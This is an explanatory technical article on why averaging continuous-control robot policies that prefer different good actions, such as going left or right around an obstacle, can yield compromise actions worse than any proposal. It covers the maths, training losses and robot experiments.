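# Compromise actions when averaging continuous-control policies that prefer different good actions

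## Combining several controllers, and the obstacle example

A robot arm, drone or self-driving car acts through a controller, a rule that turns sensor measurements into commands, often many times a second. Researchers call this rule a policy. Some policies choose from a few discrete actions, such as opening or closing a gripper. Others choose continuous actions, such as a steering angle or the speed of a joint, which can take any value within a range. The difference matters when reconciling two commands, because "open" and "close" have no midpoint, while two steering angles always have one that the wheels can carry out.

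Designers often have more than one policy for the same job. An engineer may train a neural network five times from different random starting points and keep all five, since each will have slightly different faults. A powered wheelchair may have to combine its user's joystick input with commands from an onboard planner. A group of policies that run side by side on one task is an ensemble, and each member is an actor. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The action an actor would take in the present situation is its proposal. The machine can carry out only one action at a time, so the designer needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the proposals into a single action. The simplest rule averages them.

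Averaging the actions that several actors propose can produce a compromise action, which lies between the proposals and which none of the actors proposed. Suppose an obstacle stands in the way, with room to pass on either side. Some actors propose going left and others propose going right, and all of them may be correct, but the mean of their proposals points roughly straight ahead. Averaging is better suited to five noisy readings of one temperature, where there is a single true answer and the errors partly cancel. *ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the obstacle example to explain multimodal behaviour, where several distinct actions are valid in the same situation. A mode is a separate peak in a distribution of actions, and a distribution with several peaks is multimodal. (Elsewhere in AI, the word usually means text plus images.) *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations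 with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "mode" for the passage itself, computed from the positions of nearby obstacles. With one obstacle and two gaps, the two usages agree because each gap corresponds to one peak.

### Two operations called averaging

A policy can put out one definite action, or it can put out a probability distribution from which the machine then draws its action. The usual notation π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, covers both. With n actors there are therefore two different things one could average, the actions or the distributions:

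$$\bar a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \qquad\qquad \pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

The left-hand formula gives a single number between the lowest and highest proposals. The right-hand formula averages the probabilities that the actors give each possible action. Drawing from the resulting mixture is the same as picking one actor at random and doing what it proposes. If each actor proposes one definite angle, the mixture gives probability 1/n to each of those angles and zero to everything in between, so it never produces a compromise.

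The mixture and the average action ā are easy to confuse because the mixture's mean is exactly ā. The system represents both ways round the obstacle only as long as it keeps the whole distribution. Replacing the mixture with its mean, or fitting a single Gaussian to it, brings back the compromise action.

The phrase "averaged policy" can refer to different operations. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) keeps one policy for each training domain. For continuous actions, each policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian (a bell curve), and the averaged policy is the Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of theirs. Averaging two policies centred on −0.6 and 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a Gaussian centred on 0. More than 99% of its draws fall within 0.15 of straight ahead, where neither original policy would go in practice. A mixture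 of the two policies would instead draw half its actions from near −0.6 and half from near 0.6. Both the averaged Gaussian and the mixture are random, so a random policy does not necessarily keep the original policies' preferred actions separate.

When controllers choose from a discrete set of commands, it is clear when two commands cannot be averaged. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) gives the example of a person who commands "up" while the machine's own program commands "right". No third deterministic command blends the two. The paper's solution is for both parties to issue randomised commands and to blend the probabilities. Continuous commands can always be averaged, so an engineer gets no such warning when the result is a bad action.

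### Five actors and one obstacle

Let the steering command a run from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right), with 0 straight ahead. An obstacle stands straight ahead, and there are good gaps at −0.6 and +0.6. To compare actions one needs a value function, or critic: an estimate Q(s, a) of how well things will go if the machine takes action a in situation s. The situation stays fixed in this example, so s drops out, and the value is

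$$Q(a) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-0.6)^2}{0.045}\right) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a+0.6)^2}{0.045}\right)$$

Each term is a hump of height 1 over one of the gaps, and 0.045 sets the width of the humps. A command that misses the centre of a gap by 0.18 loses about half its value, and one that misses by 0.3 loses 86%. Straight ahead, 0.6 from both gaps, the value is 0.0007. Q is correct by construction here, whereas a critic learned from data would only approximate it.

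Five actors now make their proposals.

| | Steering a | Side | Value Q(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 | −0.62 | left | 0.99 |
| Actor 2 | −0.58 | left | 0.99 |
| Actor 3 | 0.55 | right | 0.95 |
| Actor 4 | 0.60 | right | 1.00 |
| Actor 5 | 0.65 | right | 0.95 |
| Mean of the five | 0.12 | neither | 0.006 |

Any of the five proposed actions would work. Their mean is slightly to the right of straight ahead, because three of the five go right, and its value is less than a hundredth of the worst proposal's.

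A mixture of the same five actors, which picks one of their proposed actions at random, has an expected value of about 0.975, the average of the five actions' values. Even an unlucky draw has a value of 0.95, whereas the mean action has a value of only 0.006. For any Q and any set of definite proposals, an action picked at random from the set is never worse than the worst proposal, but the mean action can be.

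Averaging within each group raises the value by a few hundredths. The two left-hand proposals have mean −0.60, which is at the centre of the gap and has a value of 1.00, slightly more than either proposal. The three right-hand proposals average 0.60, which also has a value of 1.00. Averaging across the two groups loses nearly all of the value. Whether averaging helps or hurts depends on the shape of Q between the proposals.

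The mean can be a poor action even when a clear majority of the actors agree. If two actors stay at −0.6 while more are added at +0.6, the mean moves right slowly, and its value passes one half only once there are twelve actors on the right. With five on the right, the mean is still at 0.26, where its value is below 0.1. With the original five actors, drawing one proposal at random, following the larger group, or using Q to choose among the proposals would each give an action with a value of at least 0.95, though each rule has drawbacks.

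### Where such averages arise

The actors being averaged can be people, or a single policy at different times, as well as separate programs. Compromise actions probably arise most often from training. In behavioural cloning, a developer trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce recorded demonstrations. If the training penalises the squared error, the best single answer to conflicting demonstrations is their mean, and as Peng and colleagues put it, the mean of a left and a right detour points into the obstacle. The actors here are the people who gave the demonstrations, and the trained policy reproduces only their average. Ensembles average actions deliberately because this can improve performance. In *Continuous Control With Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) found that averaging several actors trained on the same data improved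 performance on simulated control tasks. Averaging also occurs in shared control, where a person and a machine steer together. The controller in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) gives the operator's and the robot's velocity commands a weight of 0.5 each. According to *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), this sort of linear blending remains one of the most widely used methods, even though two commands that are safe separately can combine into an unsafe one. A single policy's outputs can also conflict over time. Many robot policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and predict a new one before the old one has run out. Temporal ensembling averages the actions that overlapping chunks predict for the same moment, so if the earlier chunk goes left and the later one goes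 right, the robot gets an action in between.

### A physical case: the block-pushing test

In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) set up the obstacle problem on a table. A robot arm had to push an object onto a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle, and it could go around on the left or the right. They collected 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right, and used them to train three controllers, all starting from the same pretrained image-recognition network. Each controller was given 20 trials.

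One controller was ordinary behavioural cloning with a squared-error loss. Another used implicit Q-learning, which learns a value function from recorded data and a policy that seeks high-value actions. The researchers had to add reward labels to the demonstrations to use it. The third, their own design, takes candidate actions from the training data and predicts what the camera would see after each one. It then estimates how far each predicted view is from the goal and carries out the action whose view is closest, without averaging any actions.

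Behavioural cloning succeeded in none of its 20 trials. It pushed the block forward into the obstacle, as the researchers had expected. In terms of the example above, the cloned policy had 50 proposals near one gap and 50 near the other, and output a value close to 0. Implicit Q-learning succeeded in 90% of its trials and the researchers' own method in 95%, a difference of one trial.

Even with only 20 trials, the difference between 0 and 18 successes is too large to be chance. The cloned policy's failure also can't be put down to a general inability to push. On the ordinary version of the task, with no obstacle and also 100 demonstrations, cloning succeeded 70% of the time and implicit Q-learning 65%. The experiment lacks a run in which all the demonstrations go round the same side, which would have separated the harm done by averaging from any extra difficulty the obstacle brings. Averaging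 is still by far the most likely explanation, because two other methods learned the task from the same demonstrations and the cloned policy pushed the block straight ahead. The set-up is also close to the worst case for averaging, since the demonstrations are evenly split and the obstacle is exactly where the mean points.

A similar later test found far fewer failures. In *Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy*, Fujita, Ichiwara and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to reach round an obstacle for a plastic bottle, using 48 demonstrations that again split evenly between left and right. They counted a trial as "mode averaging" if the arm hit the front of the obstacle or strayed from the direction of the target. Their deterministic network, which outputs only one action per situation, failed this way in 7.0% of 200 trials. Versions that output a mixture of Gaussians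 did so in 0 to 2.5%. One plausible reason the deterministic network failed in only 7% of trials, rather than all of them, is that it has a memory of earlier steps. Once the arm has drifted slightly to one side, its recent movements indicate which route it is on, and the demonstrations no longer conflict. Fujita and colleagues did not test that explanation, though it fits their plots of the network's internal state, in which the trajectories overlap until about step 17.

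Many robot tasks have no such fork. Jia and colleagues report that clearly distinct actions for one situation occur in only a small part of robot tasks, and that in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, the demonstrated actions for the same observation differ only slightly. Averaging should then do little harm, as with the two left-hand actors above. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) tests this directly by drawing 16 action chunks from one trained policy each time the robot replans and executing their mean. Average success did not fall on any of the three benchmarks, although some tasks got better and others worse, and the experimenters ran each condition only once.

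## When the midpoint is worse than every proposal

Averaging 16 action chunks from one policy did no harm, but averaging left and right detours sent a block into an obstacle. The results differed because of the value of the actions between the proposals. In a fixed situation, the value function Q depends only on the action, and concavity or quasi-concavity of Q limits how much value averaging can lose.

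### Concave and quasi-concave values

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, as on a dome. For two actions u and v and any weight λ between 0 and 1, this means

$$Q(\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v) \;\ge\; \lambda Q(u) + (1-\lambda)Q(v)$$

Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of actions. The proof in *Exact Uniform L1 Spacing for Solow-Polasky Diversity* (2026) adds one point at a time. The mean of n proposals is a blend of the mean of the first n − 1, with weight (n − 1)/n, and the last proposal, with weight 1/n. Therefore

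$$Q(\bar a_n) \;\ge\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,Q(\bar a_{n-1}) + \frac{1}{n}\,Q(a_n) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q(a_i)$$

where the last step uses the result for n − 1 proposals. So if Q is concave, the mean action is at least as good as the average proposal, which is what a random draw from the proposals would give in expectation. If Q is strictly concave (its graph has no straight stretches), the mean is strictly better unless all the proposals are identical.

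In the five-actor example, Q is concave only within 0.15 of the centre of each gap. The three right-hand proposals all lie inside that range, and their mean has a value of 1.00 against an average of 0.96. Further out, Q curves upward, and the guarantee fails even with a single gap. Suppose only the right-hand gap exists, one actor proposes 0.6 (value 1.00) and a faulty one proposes 0 (value 0.0003). Their mean, 0.3, has a value of 0.14, below the average of 0.50. The mean is still far better than the faulty proposal, and a weaker property than concavity is enough to guarantee that it is no worse than the worst proposal.

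If Q is quasi-concave, the mean of the proposals is never worse than the worst proposal. Q is quasi-concave if, for every threshold c, the actions with value at least c form a convex set, meaning a set that contains everything between any two of its members. For a single steering command, this means that Q rises to one peak or plateau and then falls. Let c be the value of the worst proposal. All the proposals then belong to the set of actions with value at least c. Because that set is convex, it also contains their mean, so the mean has value at least c.

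Conversely, if Q is not quasi-concave, there are two actions u and v with value at least c and an action w between them with value below c. If Q is also continuous, let p and q be the nearest actions to w with value c, p on the side towards u and q on the side towards v. Every action strictly between p and q has value below c, including their midpoint, so two actors that proposed p and q would each do better than their plain average. A mean can therefore be worse than every proposal exactly when Q is not quasi-concave.

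The obstacle example does not meet that condition. The actions with a value of at least 0.5 form two separate intervals, from about −0.78 to −0.42 and from 0.42 to 0.78, and the mean of the five proposals, 0.12, falls between them. The same split occurs at every threshold from just above 0.0007, the value of going straight ahead, up to the top of the humps.

A dip in Q somewhere doesn't make every average bad. If the obstacle had a third gap through its middle, the mean of a left and a right proposal could pass through that gap. In some tasks the midpoint is the best of the available actions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a drone on the centreline of a narrow gate, with a controller limited to maximum or minimum thrust. Acting in discrete time steps, the controller can flip back and forth between the two. The paper's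 remedy is to add the midpoint thrust to the candidates and use it when it scores best.

Value functions with several peaks occur in practice. *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions* (2024) shows one for a pendulum-balancing task in which some actions are invalid or unsafe, and an actor that got stuck on one of the lower peaks. A policy can also settle on a compromise without averaging proposals. In *PFPN*, Xu and Karamouzas (2021) consider a policy whose actions follow a single bell curve. Training moves the centre towards sampled actions that did better than expected and away from those that did worse. They note that the policy is hard to improve if the reward is symmetric around the centre. In the obstacle example, a bell curve centred on 0 would be hard to improve because the pulls to the left and right cancel.

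### Why averaging is attractive

Now suppose there is one good action a\*, and each actor proposes it with an error that has mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent, the error of the mean of n proposals has standard deviation σ/√n, which is about 0.045 for five actors with σ = 0.1. With a single gap and normally distributed errors, the expected value rises from 0.83 for one actor to 0.96 for the mean of five.

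Errors that tend to point the same way cancel less. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two actors. The variance of a sum of n errors contains n variances, each σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Averaging divides that total by n², so, as *Hear Both Sides* (2026) derives,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar a) = \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Dividing n by the numerator, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, gives the number of independent actors that would do equally well. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies this formula to panels of language models that act as judges, points out that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ for positive ρ. For σ = 0.1 the figures are:

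| Correlation ρ | Error of the mean of five | Effective number of actors | Error with unlimited actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.060 | 2.8 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 | 1.7 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 0.096 | 1.1 | 0.095 |

If the actors' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of actors does no better than averaging five independent ones. Actors trained on the same data probably share many of their errors, so an engineer who trains five copies of a network should expect a smaller reduction in error than five independent actors would give.

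There is also an exact identity behind the appeal of averaging, which needs no assumption about independence or bias. For any target a\*,

$$(\bar a - a^*)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - a^*)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The right side is the average squared error of the proposals minus a measure of how much they disagree. The mean's squared error is therefore never larger than the proposals' average squared error, and the gap grows with the disagreement.

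*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in forecasts, combining probabilities from five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events. The best team of five forecasts never came from a single model. Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace. It ranked only third on its own, but its forecasts resembled the others' least. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The researchers computed no confidence intervals and trust the ranking more than the sizes of the differences, but the pattern matches the identity's prediction.

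The same identity holds in the obstacle example, but it isn't useful there. With the right-hand gap, 0.6, as the target, the five proposals have an average squared error of 0.58 and their mean has a squared error of 0.23, so averaging more than halves the error. Yet the mean action has a value of only 0.006. Squared distance from a single target is the wrong measure when there are two targets, and the formula treats disagreement between the two sides as noise.

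The distance between proposals can suggest which case applies. If their errors are independent with standard deviation 0.1, the difference between two proposals has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The left and right groups are 1.2 apart, more than eight times that, and noise around a single answer would practically never produce such a gap. This check requires knowing the usual size of the errors.

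### Safe actions that do not form a convex set

A hard safety rule can be written as a score of 1 for allowed actions and 0 for forbidden ones. This score is quasi-concave exactly when the set of allowed actions is convex, in which case any average of allowed actions is also allowed.

A common kind of safety rule uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may take only actions that keep h from falling too fast as it nears zero. In continuous time, and for machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, this rule is a linear inequality in the action, so the average of two allowed actions is also allowed. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that choosing an action under the rule is generally a nonconvex problem in discrete time. The controller then holds each action for a whole time step,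 and if the step is long enough, the average of two actions that would take a vehicle past opposite sides of a post could drive it into the post. Because the problem is nonconvex, the paper's system samples thousands of actions and tests each one.

Even where the allowed set is convex, averaging can produce a safe action that makes no progress. For example, when a vehicle's front is almost touching a post, the barrier condition lets it move left or right but hardly forward. If one policy proposes moving left and another proposes moving right at the same speed, the average velocity is close to zero and the vehicle stays where it is. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) reports that controllers based on barrier functions can produce such deadlocks in obstacle avoidance.

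### Angles and rotations

Two actors propose headings of +170° and −170°. The headings are only 20° apart, on either side of 180°, but their arithmetic mean is 0°, the opposite direction. The actors nearly agree, and the error comes from the numbering, which jumps from +180° to −180° even though the physical direction doesn't change.

One remedy is to average the headings as unit vectors. Their sideways components of +0.17 and −0.17 cancel, and they share a backward component of 0.98, so their mean points to 180°, as it should. The mean is slightly shorter than 1, though, and a similar problem arises with rotation matrices, the arrays of numbers used to rotate coordinates. Khan, Ye and Chirikjian (2025), in *Means of Random Variables in Lie Groups*, point out that the arithmetic mean of rotation matrices is generally not a rotation matrix. A designer can project it back to the nearest rotation,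 or instead use the Fréchet mean, which is the rotation with the smallest total squared distance to those being averaged.

The Fréchet mean needn't be unique. For headings of +90° and −90°, 0° and 180° are equally good answers, and the mean arrow has length zero. Khan and colleagues suggest adding a tiny amount of noise to the data when the projection is undefined, which produces an answer but makes the choice between the two random.

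Averaging can also fail for rotations in three dimensions. Quaternions, which use four numbers, represent every rotation twice, as q and as −q. Averaging the two gives zero, even though both represent the same orientation. Schuck, Samy and Schoellig (2025), in *A Primer on SO(3) Action Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that no system of three numbers can describe all rotations smoothly and without singularities. They trained policies to turn an object to a target orientation, with 50 runs for each notation. With PPO, a widely used training algorithm, policies using rotation matrices scored −5.4 and those using quaternions scored −11.5, where scores closer to zero are better. They attribute the weakness of quaternions to the double representation, since a policy whose action distribution has one peak can't represent two equivalent answers. Expressing each action as a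 small rotation from the machine's current orientation was the most reliable choice.

That choice also fixes the first example. From a present heading of 175°, the two proposals are turns of −5° and +15°, and their mean is a turn of +5°, to 180°. *SLA* (2026), a robot model, computes differences between orientations similarly, by composing rotations instead of subtracting their coordinates. Subtraction would turn the 20° step from 170° to −170° into a false step of −340°. In its tests on 50 simulated tasks, the average success rate ranged from 62.9% to 79.2% depending on the notation used for those differences. The tests did not compare composition with subtraction, so they do not measure how much harm the wrap-around would have done.

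Computing the mean correctly on the circle fixes only the errors caused by how angles are numbered. If one actor proposes going around an obstacle at +60° and the other at −60°, the Fréchet mean is 0°, which leads straight into the obstacle.

### Several dimensions at once

Most machines take several commands at once, and averaging actions averages each command separately. Checking the commands one at a time can miss cases where the average is worse than every proposal. Suppose a car must avoid an obstacle in its lane. Let x be how hard it swerves and b how hard it brakes, both from 0 to 1, and suppose the car escapes if either is at least 0.6. For any fixed amount of braking, the swerves that work form a single interval, and the same holds for braking at any fixed swerve. Success is therefore quasi-concave in each command separately but not in both together. If one actor proposes a swerve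 of 0.8 with no braking and the other proposes braking of 0.8 with no swerve, both proposals avoid the obstacle, but their average is 0.4 of each, which hits it.

Avoiding the mean doesn't help if the rule still treats the dimensions separately. Drawing the swerve and the braking from independently chosen actors gives neither a quarter of the time. For an arm with seven joints and two equally likely plans, independent draws take all seven commands from the same plan only once in 64 times. Many learned policies draw each dimension independently. The policy in *PFPN* can have several peaks for each joint, but it still draws each joint's command separately. Xu and Karamouzas nevertheless found that it imitated recorded human and animal movements better than single bell curves did, or learned faster. Imitating one recorded movement probably leaves few points where the joints could follow different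 plans. Where such points exist, the rule has to choose among whole actions.

### Why continuous steering has to cross the middle

A rule whose output varies continuously with the situation can't switch from one good action to another without passing through the actions between them, and better weights don't change this. Suppose an obstacle lies ahead on the centre line, and let y be the vehicle's distance to the right of that line. At y = −1 metre the rule steers left, at −0.6, and at y = +1 metre it steers right, at +0.6. By the intermediate value theorem, the command takes every value from −0.6 to 0.6 somewhere between those two positions, including exactly 0 and all the other poor actions between −0.42 and 0.42.

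The argument applies to any continuous path of situations along which the action changes from "left" to "right", whether position, speed or camera angle varies. The change is harmless if the action passes through "straight" where going straight is fine, for instance while the obstacle is still far away. If the obstacle stays close along the whole path, going straight is not fine anywhere on it.

An average of continuous actors with continuously varying weights is itself continuous, so weighting can't avoid the crossing. Suppose a left-hand and a right-hand actor always propose −0.6 and +0.6, and the weight on the right-hand actor rises with y along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−y/τ)), where τ sets how gradual the change is. The command is then 0.6 · tanh(y/2τ), and its value is below one half in a strip about 3.5τ wide. The strip is 35 centimetres wide when τ is 10 centimetres, and 3.5 millimetres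 wide when τ is 1 millimetre. Adding a bias towards one actor moves the strip sideways. Making the weights change more sharply narrows the strip, but only a discontinuous jump in the weights removes it.

The intermediate value theorem applies to one command at one moment, and a vehicle that goes straight now might still swerve a metre later. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider whole journeys. Suppose vehicles start at every point of a line across the road, all under the same continuous policy. If the vehicle dynamics are smooth enough, nearby starts lead to nearby positions at every later moment, so the vehicles always form an unbroken curve, like a stretchable rope. If the left end passes the obstacle on the left and the right end passes it on the right, the whole curve can reach the open road beyond only by crossing the obstacle.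 So some vehicle that starts in between either collides or never reaches the open road.

A continuous policy can avoid hitting the obstacle by sending every vehicle around the same side, though some must then take long detours. But Zou and colleagues prove that when the possible starting points surround the obstacle and the goal region does not, no continuous policy is both safe and successful from every start. The result assumes that the policy reacts only to the current state, without memory or randomness.

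The prediction also held in tests. Simulated cars with a continuous policy appeared safe during training, when the starting points were random, but a start on the centre line led to a violation. The range of bad starts was less than a centimetre wide. Similarly, a warehouse robot travelling at 0.3 metres per second under a continuous policy avoided a square obstacle from the sides but collided with it from the centre. A policy that could jump avoided the obstacle from every position tried. These runs demonstrate the mechanism but do not measure how often it would cause a collision in ordinary use.

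Whether a strip that narrow matters depends on where machines usually start. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) shows that neural networks can approximate optimal policies with jumps well, provided the system has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump. Random starting positions meet that condition. But a lane-keeping controller constantly steers towards the centre line, so an obstacle in the middle of the lane puts the bad strip exactly where the controller holds the car. Sharper weights help much less there than the strip's narrowness suggests.

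A controller can avoid this obstruction if it is allowed to be discontinuous, keep memory or act randomly. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* divides the space around an obstacle into two overlapping regions, each with its own steering rule, and switches between the rules. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (Elamvazhuthi, 2026) shows that when noise is added to the commands, simple rules bring the system to its target from any start in a connected region with obstacles, although an obstacle with a hollow in it may delay the system for a long time. Randomness can also preserve continuity in the probabilities of actions. In a mixture of the left-hand and right-hand actors, the probability of going right can rise smoothly from 0 to 1 as the vehicle's position changes, while every draw is still −0.6 or +0.6.

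## Averaging conflicting demonstrations in training

Behavioural cloning averages actions during training, before any controller runs. The network outputs one action for each situation, so when the demonstrations disagree, the loss function determines which action it learns. One can calculate that action exactly for squared error and absolute error, two of the most common loss functions.

### The mean and the median

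Fix a situation s and let μ be the mean of the actions demonstrated there, E[a | s]. If the network outputs c, its expected squared error is E[(a − c)² | s]. Writing a − c as (a − μ) + (μ − c) and expanding the square gives three terms. The cross term, 2(μ − c)·E[a − μ | s], vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero, which leaves

$$E\big[(a-c)^2 \mid s\big] = \operatorname{Var}(a \mid s) + (\mu - c)^2$$

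The variance does not depend on c, so the loss is lowest at c = μ, the conditional mean. The same holds for each component of a vector of commands. If a policy outputs a single bell curve and learns by maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, the best centre for the curve is also the conditional mean.

A robot dataset rarely contains exactly the same situation twice. But a network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so in practice it averages over demonstrations from nearby situations.

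With absolute error, the loss is E[|a − c|]. Raising c by a tiny amount δ adds δ to the error for every demonstration below c and subtracts δ for every one above it. The loss therefore falls as long as more demonstrations lie above c than below, and it is lowest at the median. If the five steering commands from the obstacle example were demonstrations, minimizing squared error would give their mean, 0.12, with a value of 0.006, while minimizing absolute error would give their median, 0.55, with a value of 0.95.

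The median is safe there because three of the five go right. Suppose instead that 50 demonstrators steer at −0.6 and 50 at +0.6. For any output c between these values, half the errors are c + 0.6 and the other half are 0.6 − c, so the average error is 0.6. Steering straight at the obstacle then has the same average error as steering for a gap, and the output depends on incidental details of training.

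Absolute error also treats each command separately. Suppose a lorry pulls out in front of a car, and the driver can escape by swerving, braking or accelerating. If a third of the demonstrations show each response, each command is zero in two thirds of them. The median of every command is therefore zero, and the car drives on as before.

Christopher Bishop's 1994 report *Mixture Density Networks* is an early statement of the problem. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, cite it for a standard robotics example, inverse kinematics, which means finding joint angles that put a robot's hand at a given point. An arm with two links of length 1 can reach a point 1.41 away by bending the elbow 90° one way and turning the shoulder 45° the other way, or by using the mirror image of that posture. Averaging the two sets of joint angles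 gives a straight arm, which puts the hand at a distance of 2, past the point. A mixture density network outputs several weighted bell curves, so a separate curve can cover each solution.

### Disagreement within and between modes

Even the best possible network cannot bring the squared error below the variance of the demonstrated actions. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation*, split this remaining loss in two. Let m be the mode that a demonstration belongs to, such as "left" or "right". The law of total variance gives

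$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid s) = \underbrace{E_m\big[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid s, m)\big]}_{\text{within modes}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m\big(E[a \mid s, m]\big)}_{\text{between modes}}$$

The within-mode term comes from small differences among demonstrators who made the same choice, and the between-mode term from the distance between the choices. For the five steering commands, the total is 0.347, of which 0.001 lies within modes and 0.346 between them. A network trained on these commands would have a large remaining error even though every demonstrator steered accurately. The size of the loss alone is not enough to tell whether demonstrators were sloppy or chose different routes.

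A lower loss doesn't mean a better action either. A policy that always steers at 0.60 has an average squared error of 0.58 on these five demonstrations, because it is far off whenever the demonstrator went left. The mean action, 0.12, has an error of only 0.35, even though its value is 0.006 and the value of steering at 0.60 is 1.00. An engineer who chose between the two policies by their error on held-out demonstrations would pick the one that drives into the obstacle.

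Lei and colleagues use the split to argue for training two networks. One chooses a coarse movement from a small set, usually 64, extracted from the demonstrations in an earlier training stage. The other fills in the exact actions for that movement. They prove that conditioning on the coarse movement lowers the minimum squared error by the between-mode term. This applies to the second network, which receives the mode of each demonstration as an input during training. It doesn't extend to the whole system at run time, because the first network's input is only the situation, which doesn't include which way a particular demonstrator went. If it always picks "right", the system's error on the five demonstrations is the 0.58 above. The two-stage design is attractive because it keeps to an action that somebody demonstrated, which squared error doesn't measure.

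They also compared their system with plain regression on four tasks with a real robot arm. Regression succeeded in 20% of trials at picking up a cube, 40% at placing a toy in a cabinet, and 0% at both wiping a table and putting a toy into one of several bins. Their system scored between 70% and 90%. The failures at wiping and binning fit the averaging explanation because both tasks allow several correct movements, but these were also the two tasks that used a hand with 12 joints. The regression network was also small, with three layers, so its size may have contributed as much to its low scores as its loss function did.

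### Tasks built to contain conflict

Datres and colleagues designed four navigation tasks with conflicting demonstrations. In each task, a point moves across a flat square among obstacles, and 1,000 demonstrations are spread evenly over the possible routes. Circle has two possible routes. Sequential has two left-or-right decisions in a row, Radial has sixteen goals spaced evenly around the start, and Corridor has sixteen corridors between one start and one endpoint. The policy receives one picture of the scene and outputs the whole 60-step path, with no later correction. A path counts as a success if it hits nothing, ends near a valid endpoint and is not much shorter than the demonstrated paths.

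The table compares a regression network, which outputs one path, with seven generative policies, which learn a distribution of paths and sample from it. Success rates are averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Routes | Regression | Seven generative policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0.00 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 to 0.96 |
| Radial | 16 | 0.00 | 0.34 to 0.52 |
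| Corridor | 16 | 0.00 | 0.40 to 0.52 |

The regression network's paths ran between the valid routes in every task. On the two tasks with sixteen routes, the generative policies found nearly all of them but also produced many invalid paths, partly because a smooth sampler puts some probability on the space between routes.

The regression network probably trained on absolute error, the default for the other networks with a deterministic output, so the zeros are not evidence that only squared error fails. The median minimizes absolute error, but it doesn't help when there is an even number of equally common routes, as in all four tasks. In Corridor, eight routes lie on each side of the middle obstacle of the fifteen, so a path through that obstacle has as many demonstrations to its left as to its right. Absolute error might have done better if one route had been clearly in the majority.

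The researchers also ran a test on a surgical robot, which had to grasp a piece of bowel tissue in a model abdomen. A sensitive area lay in the middle, with a safe place to grasp on either side, and the 90 demonstrations were split evenly between the two sides. Each policy had 20 trials. The regression policy failed all 20, and its path led into the sensitive area every time. It replanned after every two actions from the instrument's current position, so it could in principle have followed whichever side it had drifted towards, but it did not. Fujita and colleagues' deterministic network, which seldom averaged, also had a memory of its earlier steps.

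One of the generative policies lost one of the two grasps during training and always reached for the same side, but it still succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. The four policies that kept both grasps succeeded in 19, 17, 16 and 13. Losing a grasp therefore reduced success little or not at all here, whereas averaging the two led to complete failure. A policy with only one grasp would do worse if something blocked that side, but the experiment did not test this.

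### Generative policies that average anyway

Some generative policies can average as regression does. One common design adds a code z to the network's input. During training, a second network computes z from the demonstrated action, so z can record that this demonstrator went left. At run time there is no demonstration to encode, so the system draws z at random. To keep the random codes similar to those seen in training, the loss includes a penalty, with strength β, on how much z depends on the demonstrated action.

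If the penalty is too strong, the code carries no information about the route, and the network that receives it faces the same conflicting targets as plain regression. Datres and colleagues derive a bound on how strong the penalty can be. Recovering one of K equally common routes without error takes at least log K units of information, or somewhat less if a few errors are acceptable. If training reaches the lowest possible loss, the code can carry at most C/β, where C is the loss of a policy that ignores the code. In Circle, C is 0.459 and getting the route right 90% of the time takes 0.368 units, so that accuracy is impossible when β is above 1.25.

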